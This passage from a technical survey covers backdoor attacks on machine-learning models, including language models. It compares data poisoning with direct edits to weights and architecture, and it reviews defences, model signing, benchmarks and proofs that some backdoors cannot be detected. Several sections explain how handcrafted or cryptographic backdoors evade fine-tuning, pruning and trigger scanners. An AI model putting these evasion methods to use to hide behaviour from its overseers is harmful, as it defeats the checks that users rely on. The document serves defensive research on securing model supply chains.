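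Adding a class for attacks on the training process still doesn't separate attackers by who runs the training. A hired trainer who uses standard code on poisoned images is grouped with an outsider who only supplies poisoned data. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe BadNets as an attack by someone who can only corrupt data, although BadNets includes the case of a malicious hired trainer. The added class also leaves edits to the weights grouped with changes to the architecture.

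One attack on federated learning is hard to classify even with three classes. A participant edits a local model by hand and reports the resulting gradient in every round. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this a model attack and treat it separately from both poisoned data and arbitrary gradients. The participant modifies the local model's weights directly, but this also interferes with the server's ongoing training run, and nobody edits the resulting shared model itself.

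## Which defences are open to which defender

A defender can use a defence only if they have access to the dataset or model it works on. Someone with a suspicious dataset can search it for stop signs with stickers, but someone who can only send pictures to a model over the internet has no training images to search or weights to repair.

### How each family works

A backdoor attack succeeds only if the model contains the backdoor, the input contains the trigger, and the two match. Li and colleagues compare this to opening a lock with a key and group defences by which of these conditions they prevent.

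Filtering the training data keeps the backdoor out of the model. The defender trains a network on the suspicious data and records its internal representation g_i of each image. Stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs tend to stand apart from genuine speed-limit signs, because the network recognises them by the sticker. One method scores each image by

s_i = (u · (g_i − μ))²

where μ is the average representation in the class and u is the direction in which the class varies most. The defender removes the images with the highest scores.

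The same calculation shows that filtering becomes difficult when the poisoned share is small. If a share q of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned image lies at a distance d from the average clean one, the gap between the two groups adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance. This is 0.09d² when q is 10% but only about 0.001d² when q is 0.1%, so the ordinary differences between road signs can hide it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise report that filtering works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data.

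A defender can also change the training procedure so that poisoned examples have less effect. One method makes the network unlearn the examples it learned fastest, because networks have been observed to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Another splits the dataset into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. If adding an image doesn't change how the others are split, each poisoned image can influence only one classifier. Suppose 70 of 100 classifiers call a sign a stop sign and 30 call it a speed-limit sign. The attacker has to change 20 votes to force a tie, so 19 poisoned images can't change the answer. This mathematical guarantee covers only attacks through the data, because rigged loss code would affect all 100 classifiers.

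Trigger reconstruction starts from the finished model. For each class y, the defender looks for a small patch that makes the model give the answer y whatever the image shows:

min over m and p of Σ L(f_θ((1 − m)⊙x + m⊙p), y) + λ‖m‖₁

Here p is the pattern of the patch, m marks the pixels it covers, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term penalises large patches. A patch would normally have to cover much of the picture to turn every sign into a "no entry" sign. If a small square is enough to turn every sign into a speed-limit sign, that class stands out from the others, and the square is probably close to the real trigger.

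This search needs the model, some clean images and a list of possible answers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it generally assumes a fixed pattern. Most versions need the weights, but Li and colleagues describe a few that use only the model's answers. A defender can instead train a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, although one such method requires thousands of example models.

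Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, and defenders often follow it with fine-tuning on clean examples. Both methods change the weights, so the defender needs the model files. A backdoor may survive these defences.

Screening works on the inputs to a model in use. One method lays various other pictures over each image and compares the model's answers. The answers for an ordinary stop sign change with the overlay, but the model may keep giving the attacker's answer for a sign with the trigger. The defender only needs to query the model, although ten overlays mean ten extra queries per image. Another method shrinks or flips each image before the model sees it, because many backdoors work much less reliably when their trigger changes slightly.

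Inspecting the architecture means reading the model's code or comparing it with a trusted copy. A defender can check origin without examining behaviour, by finding out who published a dataset, program or model, whether the files have changed since then, and what the publisher recorded about how they were made.

Many of these defences also need examples that the defender knows to be clean. This is true of more than 20 of the 32 defences that Wu and colleagues implemented in BackdoorBench.

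### Four defenders

| Defence | Trains on collected data | Hires a training service | Downloads weights | Only calls an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Yes | Only the data it sends, not what the service adds | Only data the supplier releases | No |
| Training that resists poison | Yes | No, unless it can verify what the service ran | Only in its own later fine-tuning | No |
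| Reconstructing the trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, from the answers |
| Pruning or fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Screening inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the cost of extra queries |
| Inspecting the architecture | Yes, including copied code | Yes, against its own specification | Yes, or it can substitute trusted code | No |
| Checking origin | Data and training software | Records from the service | Publisher's signature and records | Only the provider's statements |

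A customer who can only send inputs to someone else's model and receive its answers, through an interface called an API, can still do some auditing. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) audits fine-tuned language models using only their outputs. It considers an attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data so that one kind of task, such as writing a short verse, takes the place of a trigger and the model inserts the attacker's chosen content whenever it does that task.

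The method compares the fine-tuned model with its base model. It measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ on prompts from 141 tasks, and picks the three tasks with the largest differences. It then collects both models' answers to those tasks and raises an alarm if a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

The auditor can make this comparison without weights or training data, but has to be able to query the base model and see the probabilities of at least the five most likely tokens. The attacker's task also has to be among those tested. A customer whose provider returns only text, or doesn't offer the base model, can't make the comparison.

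### Li and colleagues' three scenarios

Li and colleagues set out what the attacker and the defender control in three situations. In their table, the training schedule covers how training proceeds, and the inference pipeline covers what happens to an input before it reaches the deployed model.

| What the victim adopts | What the attacker controls | What the defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's dataset | Training set | Training set, schedule, model and inference pipeline |
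| Someone else's training platform | Training set and schedule | Model and inference pipeline |
| Someone else's model | Training set, schedule and model | Inference pipeline, and the model if the files are available |

From top to bottom, the attacker gains control and the defender loses it. Li and colleagues conclude that an attack designed for one scenario can also occur in those below it, and that a defence designed for one scenario can also be used in those above it. The reasoning is easy to check with sets. The attacker's capacities form a chain:

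{data} ⊂ {data, schedule} ⊂ {data, schedule, model}

An attack is possible if the attacker controls everything the attack has to change. If the attacker in one row can carry out an attack, so can the attacker in any lower row. A defence available to the defender in one row is also available to the defender in any higher row, because each defender controls at least as much as the one below.

A backdoored architecture is a possible exception to this chain. In the table, the training platform has no control over the model, because Li and colleagues assume that customers would notice a changed structure. Vassilev and colleagues, however, consider architectural backdoors possible when a customer outsources training to a cloud service. Which view is right depends on whether the customer compares the returned code with the specification. If the customer doesn't, the platform should be grouped with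 the supplier of a finished model, but the scenarios remain nested.

If a victim copies an architecture from an attacker's public code and trains it on clean data, that attacker controls only the architecture. An attacker who posts pictures of stickered stop signs controls only the data. Neither can carry out the other's attack, so the attackers don't form a single chain in which each controls everything the one before does. The table has no row for the attacker who supplies the architecture.

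When a victim runs a clean dataset through malicious training code, filtering the dataset finds nothing, because the triggered examples exist only in memory. A defender facing only a poisoned dataset controls the training schedule, but here an attacker controls part of it through a software package. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks through the source code of the training algorithm hard to mitigate. They suggest adapting methods for proving that a program does what it should, but the randomness of training makes such proofs harder.

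The claim about defences holds up better in both cases. A victim who ran the training also has the finished model, and can reconstruct triggers, prune neurons and screen inputs just as a downloader can. These methods might find a backdoor that no search of the dataset could reveal. The exception is a victim whose only images come from the suspicious collection. A downloader with its own clean photographs can use defences that this victim can't, despite controlling less of the process. A defence may also fail against a particular attack even when the defender is able to use it.

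The nesting claim therefore holds for the three attackers in the table, but real attackers may not match any of them. A victim can collect its own data, copy an architecture, install a training package and start from someone else's weights, and a different attacker could have tampered with each of these.

### What a signature proves

Checking a checkpoint's origin starts with a hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash. A publisher can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

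A model usually consists of several files, such as weights, configuration and tokenizer files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for listing the hashes of all these files and signing the list with a single signature. The user recomputes the hashes. If they match the list and the signature is valid, the files are the ones the key holder signed.

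This check doesn't test how the model behaves. A supplier who trained a model on stickered stop signs can still give it a valid signature. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries warn in guidance updated in March 2026 that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication.

| How the backdoor got in | Does checking the publisher's signature on the model reveal it? |
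|---|---|
| A stranger poisoned the training data | No |
| Someone rigged the training code | No |
| The publisher edited the weights before signing | No |
| An employee altered the model between training and publication | Only if someone also signed it at the end of training |
| A model hub altered the files after signing | Yes |
| An attacker signed altered files with a stolen key | No |
| An attacker flipped bits in the memory of a running computer | No |

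A model's signature can expose direct modifications made after signing, but not earlier modifications or poisoning of the training data. A dataset can have its own signed hash, which would reveal later changes to the dataset but not images that were already poisoned when the publisher signed it.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between training and publication. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it. The Coalition also states that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this is true only if users check the signature and know whose it should be. Otherwise, a distributor could alter the model and sign it under another name.

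A signature can also cover statements about the model. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes integrity claims (these are the files), provenance claims (this process produced the model from these inputs) and claims about properties, such as a test score. Provenance claims are the most relevant to backdoors because they describe the training, but the signature proves only who made the claim. A supplier who trained on D ∪ P can sign a statement that lists only D, although the signature would identify the supplier if the omission were discovered.

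C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording the origin of media, separates the poisoning of data, software and models in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, and proposes signed records for each. A fine-tuned model's record would name the base model and the fine-tuning data, so a user could trace the model back through earlier versions. Because an attacker can also poison a model through the order of its training data, the guidance suggests recording how a dataset is divided into batches. In one example, the architecture and the weights are separate files with separate hashes, so a user could check the architecture against a trusted copy even when the weights are new.

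In practice, signing has so far offered much less than this. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But when Maruseac and colleagues presented the standard that June, details such as training data sources were still only planned. In September, the Coalition for Secure AI still described signed provenance records as a goal for future versions of the signing software.

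An API customer can't use any of these hashes directly, because the model's files stay with the provider. C2PA proposes attaching a signed record to each output to identify the model that produced it. The customer would still have to trust the provider to name the correct model.

### One bus operator, three ways to get a model

Suppose a bus operator wants a classifier that reads road signs from cameras on its buses.

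An operator that collects photographs from the web and trains the classifier itself should check the data first. A stranger who posts pictures can tamper only with the data, and removing a poisoned image before training is easier than repairing a model afterwards. If a dataset's publisher provides hashes, the operator can use them to check that nobody has since replaced the images, for example by buying a lapsed web address. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping outside data on isolated systems until it has passed such tests. The operator can then look for stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs, and filter out images that differ from the rest of their class. It should also set aside some photographs that it took and labelled itself, since many later tests need clean examples.

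If the operator instead sends its own clean photographs to a training service, checking them again would not help, because the service could have added stickered signs to its copy. The operator should first check that the returned architecture matches the one it specified, since this is the only part of the delivery for which it has an exact reference. This comparison is quick and rules out backdoors in the architecture. The operator can go further and load the returned weights into its own copy of the code. The backdoor is more likely to be in the weights, where it is harder to see, so the operator should then search the model for triggers and perhaps fine-tune it on its own photographs.

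If the operator downloads a finished classifier, it should make its first check before opening the file. Files in some model formats can run hidden code when loaded, and the Australian guidance reports that attackers still upload such files to popular sharing platforms. This code is ordinary malware, not a backdoor in the network, but it could take over the machine on which the operator plans to test the model. The operator should confirm the publisher's signature and choose a format that can't run code. It can then load the weights into a trusted copy of the architecture and begin the same tests as in the previous case.

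In all three cases, the operator should record the hash of the version it tested so that it can detect any later change to the stored file, whoever made it.

### Does the division guide the choice?

The division between data poisoning and direct model modification is useful to an operator that trains its own classifier. If the only outside contribution is a set of photographs, data poisoning is the attack to expect, and the operator can look for it in those photographs. The division also identifies the limits of some guarantees. For example, a majority vote over 100 classifiers protects against up to a certain number of poisoned images, but not against edits to the finished classifiers.

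Knowing whether an attacker poisoned the data or modified the model directly can also save investigators a long search in the wrong place after an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a known misclassification back to the malicious training examples. If the attacker edited the weights, no such examples exist, and investigators should ask who had access to the checkpoint.

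A downloader choosing a defence usually doesn't know whether the supplier poisoned the data or edited the weights. In both cases, the checkpoint may carry the same valid signature, and the downloader can reconstruct triggers, prune, fine-tune and screen inputs. Knowing the type of attack would not make any more defences available, although it might change which one the downloader should trust.

Some defences work whether the attacker poisoned the data or modified the model directly. Sun and colleagues designed their audit for poisoned data, but its first step also found the affected subjects in models whose weights an attacker had edited, because that step uses only differences in output. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks that make a model slow or expensive to run. It treats poisoned data and altered weights as two ways to deliver the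 same attack, and groups defences by the part of the computation they limit. A cap on the number of tokens a model may generate works the same way in both cases. Backdoors that force a wrong answer have no equally simple cap, so the comparison only partly applies to them.

A downloader could sometimes find out which kind of attack to expect if the supplier released everything needed to repeat the training. The Australian guidance recommends such reproducible builds. The downloader would compute A(D; f, r) and compare its hash with that of the supplied weights θ. A match would show that nobody had edited the weights after training, but the downloader would still have to examine the data, the code, the architecture and the random choices. Repeating the training is expensive, however, and a mismatch would prove little, because the same training can give slightly different weights on different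 hardware.

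## Whether defences built for poisoned data work on edited models

A defender who has only the finished model can try the same defences however the attacker planted the backdoor, but they may not work equally well. The designers of these defences mostly studied networks that had learned a backdoor from poisoned examples. Such training can leave traces, such as dormant neurons. An attacker who edits the weights by hand does not have to leave the same traces, so a defence that looks for them should fail on an edited model. If this hypothesis is right, the division between data poisoning and direct model modification matters even to a defender who did not see how the model was made.

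A fair test would use data poisoning and direct editing to plant the same trigger in the same network, then apply the same defence to each resulting model. The two attackers would also have to be equally well prepared. An attacker who plans around a particular defence is more likely to beat it, so if only the attacker who edits the model does this, the test measures the planning as well as the editing.

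### Backdoors written by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) came close to such a test in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their attack uses neurons that contribute almost nothing to a trained network's answers on ordinary images. The attacker changes weights so that some of these neurons respond strongly to the trigger and push the output towards the chosen class. This needs 50 to 250 sample images and no training. On handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

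Because this attack leaves the training data clean, Hong and colleagues concentrated on defences for finished models. They fine-tuned both kinds of backdoored network on clean images for five passes. In a separate test, fine-pruning, they removed filters that responded weakly to clean images, accepting up to a 5% loss of accuracy. The table gives the remaining attack success rates for their convolutional networks.

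| Images and trigger | Fine-tuning, poisoned | Fine-tuning, handcrafted | Fine-pruning, poisoned | Fine-pruning, handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, checkerboard | 97% | 98% | 69% | 96% |
| House numbers, random pattern | 97% | 97% | 80% | 89% |
| Small photographs, square | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Small photographs, checkerboard | 82% | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| Small photographs, random pattern | 85% | 89% | 96% | 82% |
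| Small photographs, watermark | 96% | 92% | 98% | 81% |

The handcrafted backdoors usually survived fine-tuning slightly better than the poisoned ones. Fine-pruning weakened the poisoned backdoors more on house numbers, as the hypothesis predicts, but the handcrafted ones more on small photographs. Most of the backdoors still worked more than 80% of the time, so neither defence helped much, even on the poisoned networks.

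Hong and colleagues also designed the handcrafted backdoors to resist fine-tuning and pruning. A typical neuron outputs max(0, w·a + b), where a is its input, and when w·a + b is negative, the gradient for its weights is zero. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore doesn't change a backdoor's neurons if those images keep w·a + b negative. They set up their networks this way and avoided the filters that pruning would remove. They did not adapt the poisoned networks to either defence, so the table can't separate the effect of editing the weights directly from the effect of preparing for the defences.

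In Bober-Irizar and colleagues' experiment, a handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single pass of fine-tuning. That fine-tuning adapted the network from German to Belgian road signs, whereas Hong and colleagues fine-tuned on the original task, which required less change to the network.

Hong and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, a trigger reconstruction method that looks for small patches. On handwritten digits, it detected at most 10% of handcrafted backdoors with triggers larger than 12 by 12 pixels, while the attack still worked more than 98% of the time. With an 8-by-8 trigger, they avoided detection completely by lowering the success rate to 93%. A data poisoner can also choose a large trigger or accept a lower success rate, so these results reflect the method's assumptions about triggers and provide little evidence about how editing weights affects detection.

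Another check supports the hypothesis more clearly. Training tends to end where the loss curves sharply, so the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, has a large top eigenvalue. A network trained on triggered examples should have similar top eigenvalues on clean and triggered images. This comparison identified the poisoned backdoors but not the handcrafted ones, whose eigenvalues were 1.5 to 100 times smaller on triggered images than on clean ones. The defender has to know the trigger already, so the check cannot find a backdoor, but it might help investigators work out how a known one was inserted.

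### What the benchmarks tested

BackdoorBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers 11,492 attack–defence pairs, using 12 of the library's 20 attacks and 16 of its 32 defences. The tests cover four image datasets, four architectures and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Every combination would make 12 × 16 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 15,360 pairs, so some are missing.

The benchmark's library has no attacks that only edit weights or architecture. Its tests couldn't include them anyway, because every test uses a poisoning rate, which doesn't apply to an edited model. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a defence works on edited models, however many pairs of attacks and defences it contains.

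Poisoned models differ from one another in how well defences work on them. Most of the tested defences easily removed the backdoor left by one data poisoning attack, BadNets, but few did well against another, Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Most also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes, than on the other three datasets.

Tests on poisoned models suggest why fine-tuning on clean data might fail to remove a backdoor added by a careful edit. In tests on small photographs, four defences based on fine-tuning generally became less effective as the poisoning rate rose, then much more effective at the highest rates. Wu and colleagues looked closely at one attack, in which the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, compared with 92% at 10%. They suggest that the better-fitted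 network had less to learn from those images, so its weights changed less. An edited model that keeps its accuracy on clean data would probably resist fine-tuning for the same reason. If so, the success of fine-tuning depends mainly on how well the model fits clean data, and an attacker can achieve a good fit by either poisoning or editing.

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues tested seven defences for language models, all against data poisoning. They left weight edits and attacks on reasoning steps for later because they found no public implementations of defences against either. The table gives average success rates for five poisoning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The trigger made the model refuse a request in one task and comply with a harmful one in the other.

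| Defence | Planted refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Fine-tuning | 38% | 84% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 82% | 83% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| Changing how the model selects tokens | 18% | 84% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens | 0.1% | 42% |
| CROW, which trains for internal consistency | 5% | 86% |

Li and colleagues give 96% as the rate for harmful answers without a defence, but the five figures behind that average are identical to their results for classifying sentiment. The table therefore uses the 84% from their main results for harmful answers. Compared with that figure, only CleanGen made a clear difference to that task. The seventh defence, which uses a language model to judge whether a prompt is suspicious, was poor at recognising triggered prompts in the refusal task.

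For harmful answers, most of these defences failed even on the kind of backdoor they were tested on. CleanGen checks the tokens a model produces, so it might work equally well on an edited model, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Weight edits would also have been awkward to include because BadEdit often worked badly when Li and colleagues applied it to newer models. On film reviews, GPT-2 gave the attacker's answer to 99.5% of triggered inputs, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct did so for only 60.7%, against 48.1% without the trigger. It would be hard to measure a defence's value against a backdoor that weak. Yin and colleagues' edits do work on newer models. They tested three defences that screen inputs or add a safety reminder to the prompt, and found that these reduced the backdoors' effect but did not eliminate it.

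### Scanning weights and searching for triggers

The US intelligence programme TrojAI repeatedly held competitions to detect backdoors. Researchers usually received sample models with and without backdoors, then submitted detectors that the organisers ran on hidden models. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast. It worked best on small models when the detector had a reference set to learn from, but in large models the backdoor's effect on the statistics was too small to detect. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew.

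Wherever possible, the organisers trained their models from scratch on a mixture of clean and triggered data. They fine-tuned existing models for all the language-model rounds and some object-detection rounds. For some agents trained by reinforcement learning, they reversed the reward when the trigger appeared, which changes the training procedure. Reese and colleagues also describe model editing as a way to insert a backdoor, but their summary of the detection results does not compare edited models with trained ones. They excluded architectural backdoors because a buyer can check the network's definition against a published design.

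A weight-analysis detector trained on poisoned models may have trouble with edited ones, since its training set contains nothing like them. Trigger reconstruction should depend less on how the backdoor was inserted because it searches for an input that changes the model's answer. Reese and colleagues report that models can also develop exploitable weaknesses without an attacker, by learning misleading shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. Some of the programme's methods can help find these weaknesses, which they call natural trojans. This suggests that trigger reconstruction doesn't need traces of deliberate poisoning, but it also means that a working trigger doesn't prove an attack.

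If the defender has the original model, an edit may be easier to find than poisoning. Reese and colleagues found that fine-tuning several models from one source made detection significantly easier, because a detector could examine the difference from the source. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning changed more than 99.99% of the weights in a language model, while GPT-6 Astra's later edit changed 0.02%. If a supplier claimed to have fine-tuned a model but had changed so few weights, the defender would have reason to doubt the claim. The attacker could hide the difference by fine-tuning after the edit, and Hong and colleagues found that this did little harm to their backdoors.

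Scanning large language models is still an open problem. Reese and colleagues write that traditional detection is computationally infeasible because there are so many possible text inputs and because newer triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, are subtle. Sun and colleagues' audit avoids part of this search by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. The audit's success on models with edited weights is direct evidence against a general version of the hypothesis, although this evidence covers only the first step of one method.

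### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient scanner, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's answer by slightly changing an application, such as the last digits of the amount.

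Their proofs cover two kinds of detector. A black-box detector can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. Against it, the company can put a backdoor into any classifier h without having the training data, by adding a check for a digital signature hidden in the input:

h̃(x) = the attacker's answer if x carries a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise

The detector would have to forge a signature to find any input on which h̃ and h differ, so the proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But this guarantee holds only against queries, and someone who reads the model's code or weights might notice the added check.

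A white-box detector has a complete description of the model, including its weights, along with the training data and even the random numbers used in training. To hide a backdoor from this detector, the company follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. One of the models for which Goldwasser and colleagues prove this uses random Fourier features. In simplified form, it computes

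h(x) = sign Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

Training adjusts only the weights w_i, while the g_i and b_i are random and stay fixed. The company picks a secret vector s and draws the g_i so that each g_i·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(t + π) = −cos t, the sum changes sign and the classifier's answer flips.

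Without s, the g_i look like ordinary random numbers. Distinguishing them from random numbers would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems used in cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, based on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

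In the notation θ = A(D; f, r), the company replaces r with r′. The hardest backdoor to detect therefore belongs to neither class of the two-way division. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could achieve the same result, because existing statistical filters often detect the poisoning.

They conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. For a defender who can read the weights, their proofs support this only for the two simple kinds of model, which both keep their random numbers after training. In an ordinary deep network, training changes the initial weights, and the proofs don't establish that a pattern hidden in them would still work afterwards or stay hidden. The proofs also don't show that the backdoors attackers make in practice, such as Hong and colleagues' edits, are undetectable.

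### Why poisoned labels cannot keep a secret

The division has firmer theoretical support when the defender wants to recover the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A simple rule might look for one word, but a more complex one could accept an endless variety of inputs, so blocking known triggers would achieve little. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who teaches a model such a rule through poisoned labels can't make the rule cryptographically hard to recover.

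Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on m examples labelled according to V. If the model then reacts to all triggers and nothing else, the training procedure has learned V from m examples. A defender who also has m labelled examples can learn V by running the same procedure. If the attacker's model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly reacts to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the rule the defender learns is wrong on at most a share max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned data to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

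Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The argument assumes that the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution. Someone who downloads a model normally has no triggered examples. Kaneko also limits the result to reconstructing the rule. The result doesn't show that a defender can detect the backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour.

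Kaneko's definition of poisoning lets the attacker run the training, as long as the rule affects it only through the labels. It therefore covers a hired trainer who uses standard code. Kaneko cites *Backdoor Learning* for this definition, but that survey's poisoning class is wider, including the attack that changes only the order of the examples. An attacker who wants cryptographic secrecy has to insert the backdoor another way, such as through the random numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction or through the weights themselves. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues that writes a cryptographic check into a model's weights.

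### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered training the delivered model for a few more steps, but proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. They also proposed adding random noise to each input before the model classifies it, which can work if the noise is somewhat larger than the change that activates the backdoor. The defender therefore needs to know how large that change can be, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it. Too much noise also makes the classifier useless on clean inputs.

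*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a paper from 2025, takes up removal without detection. An older technique called self-correction shows how this can be possible when the right answers follow a simple rule. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, addition is modulo 2, and the correct answer g is linear, so that g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r). A model h agrees with g except on a share δ of all inputs, which includes every triggered one. To classify x, the defender picks a random string r and computes

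h(x + r) + h(r)

Each of the two strings given to the model is completely random on its own, even if x contains the trigger. The model answers each one wrongly with probability δ, so the result is correct with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is correct at least 98% of the time, and the defender can raise this by repeating the calculation with new random strings and taking a majority vote. The defender doesn't have to find the backdoor or know how it got there. But the method doesn't carry over to recognising road signs, because that task doesn't follow a linear rule and an image added to random noise is no longer a picture of a sign.

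Hong and colleagues do not expect any defence to find every backdoor in an arbitrary network. They compare the task to finding unknown malicious code in a compiled program. They propose that trainers supply a cryptographic proof that they followed the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss similar proofs, which would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, perhaps by letting the customer supply them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The method is better suited to customers who need only computing power than to those who rely on the trainer's expertise.

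If these proofs became practical, a customer who supplied the data, the code and the random numbers could rule out edited weights, a rigged loss function and any examples the trainer had added. A malicious training service would then have no more power over the model than an outsider who posts poisoned images online. Poisoned examples already in the customer's data would still get through.
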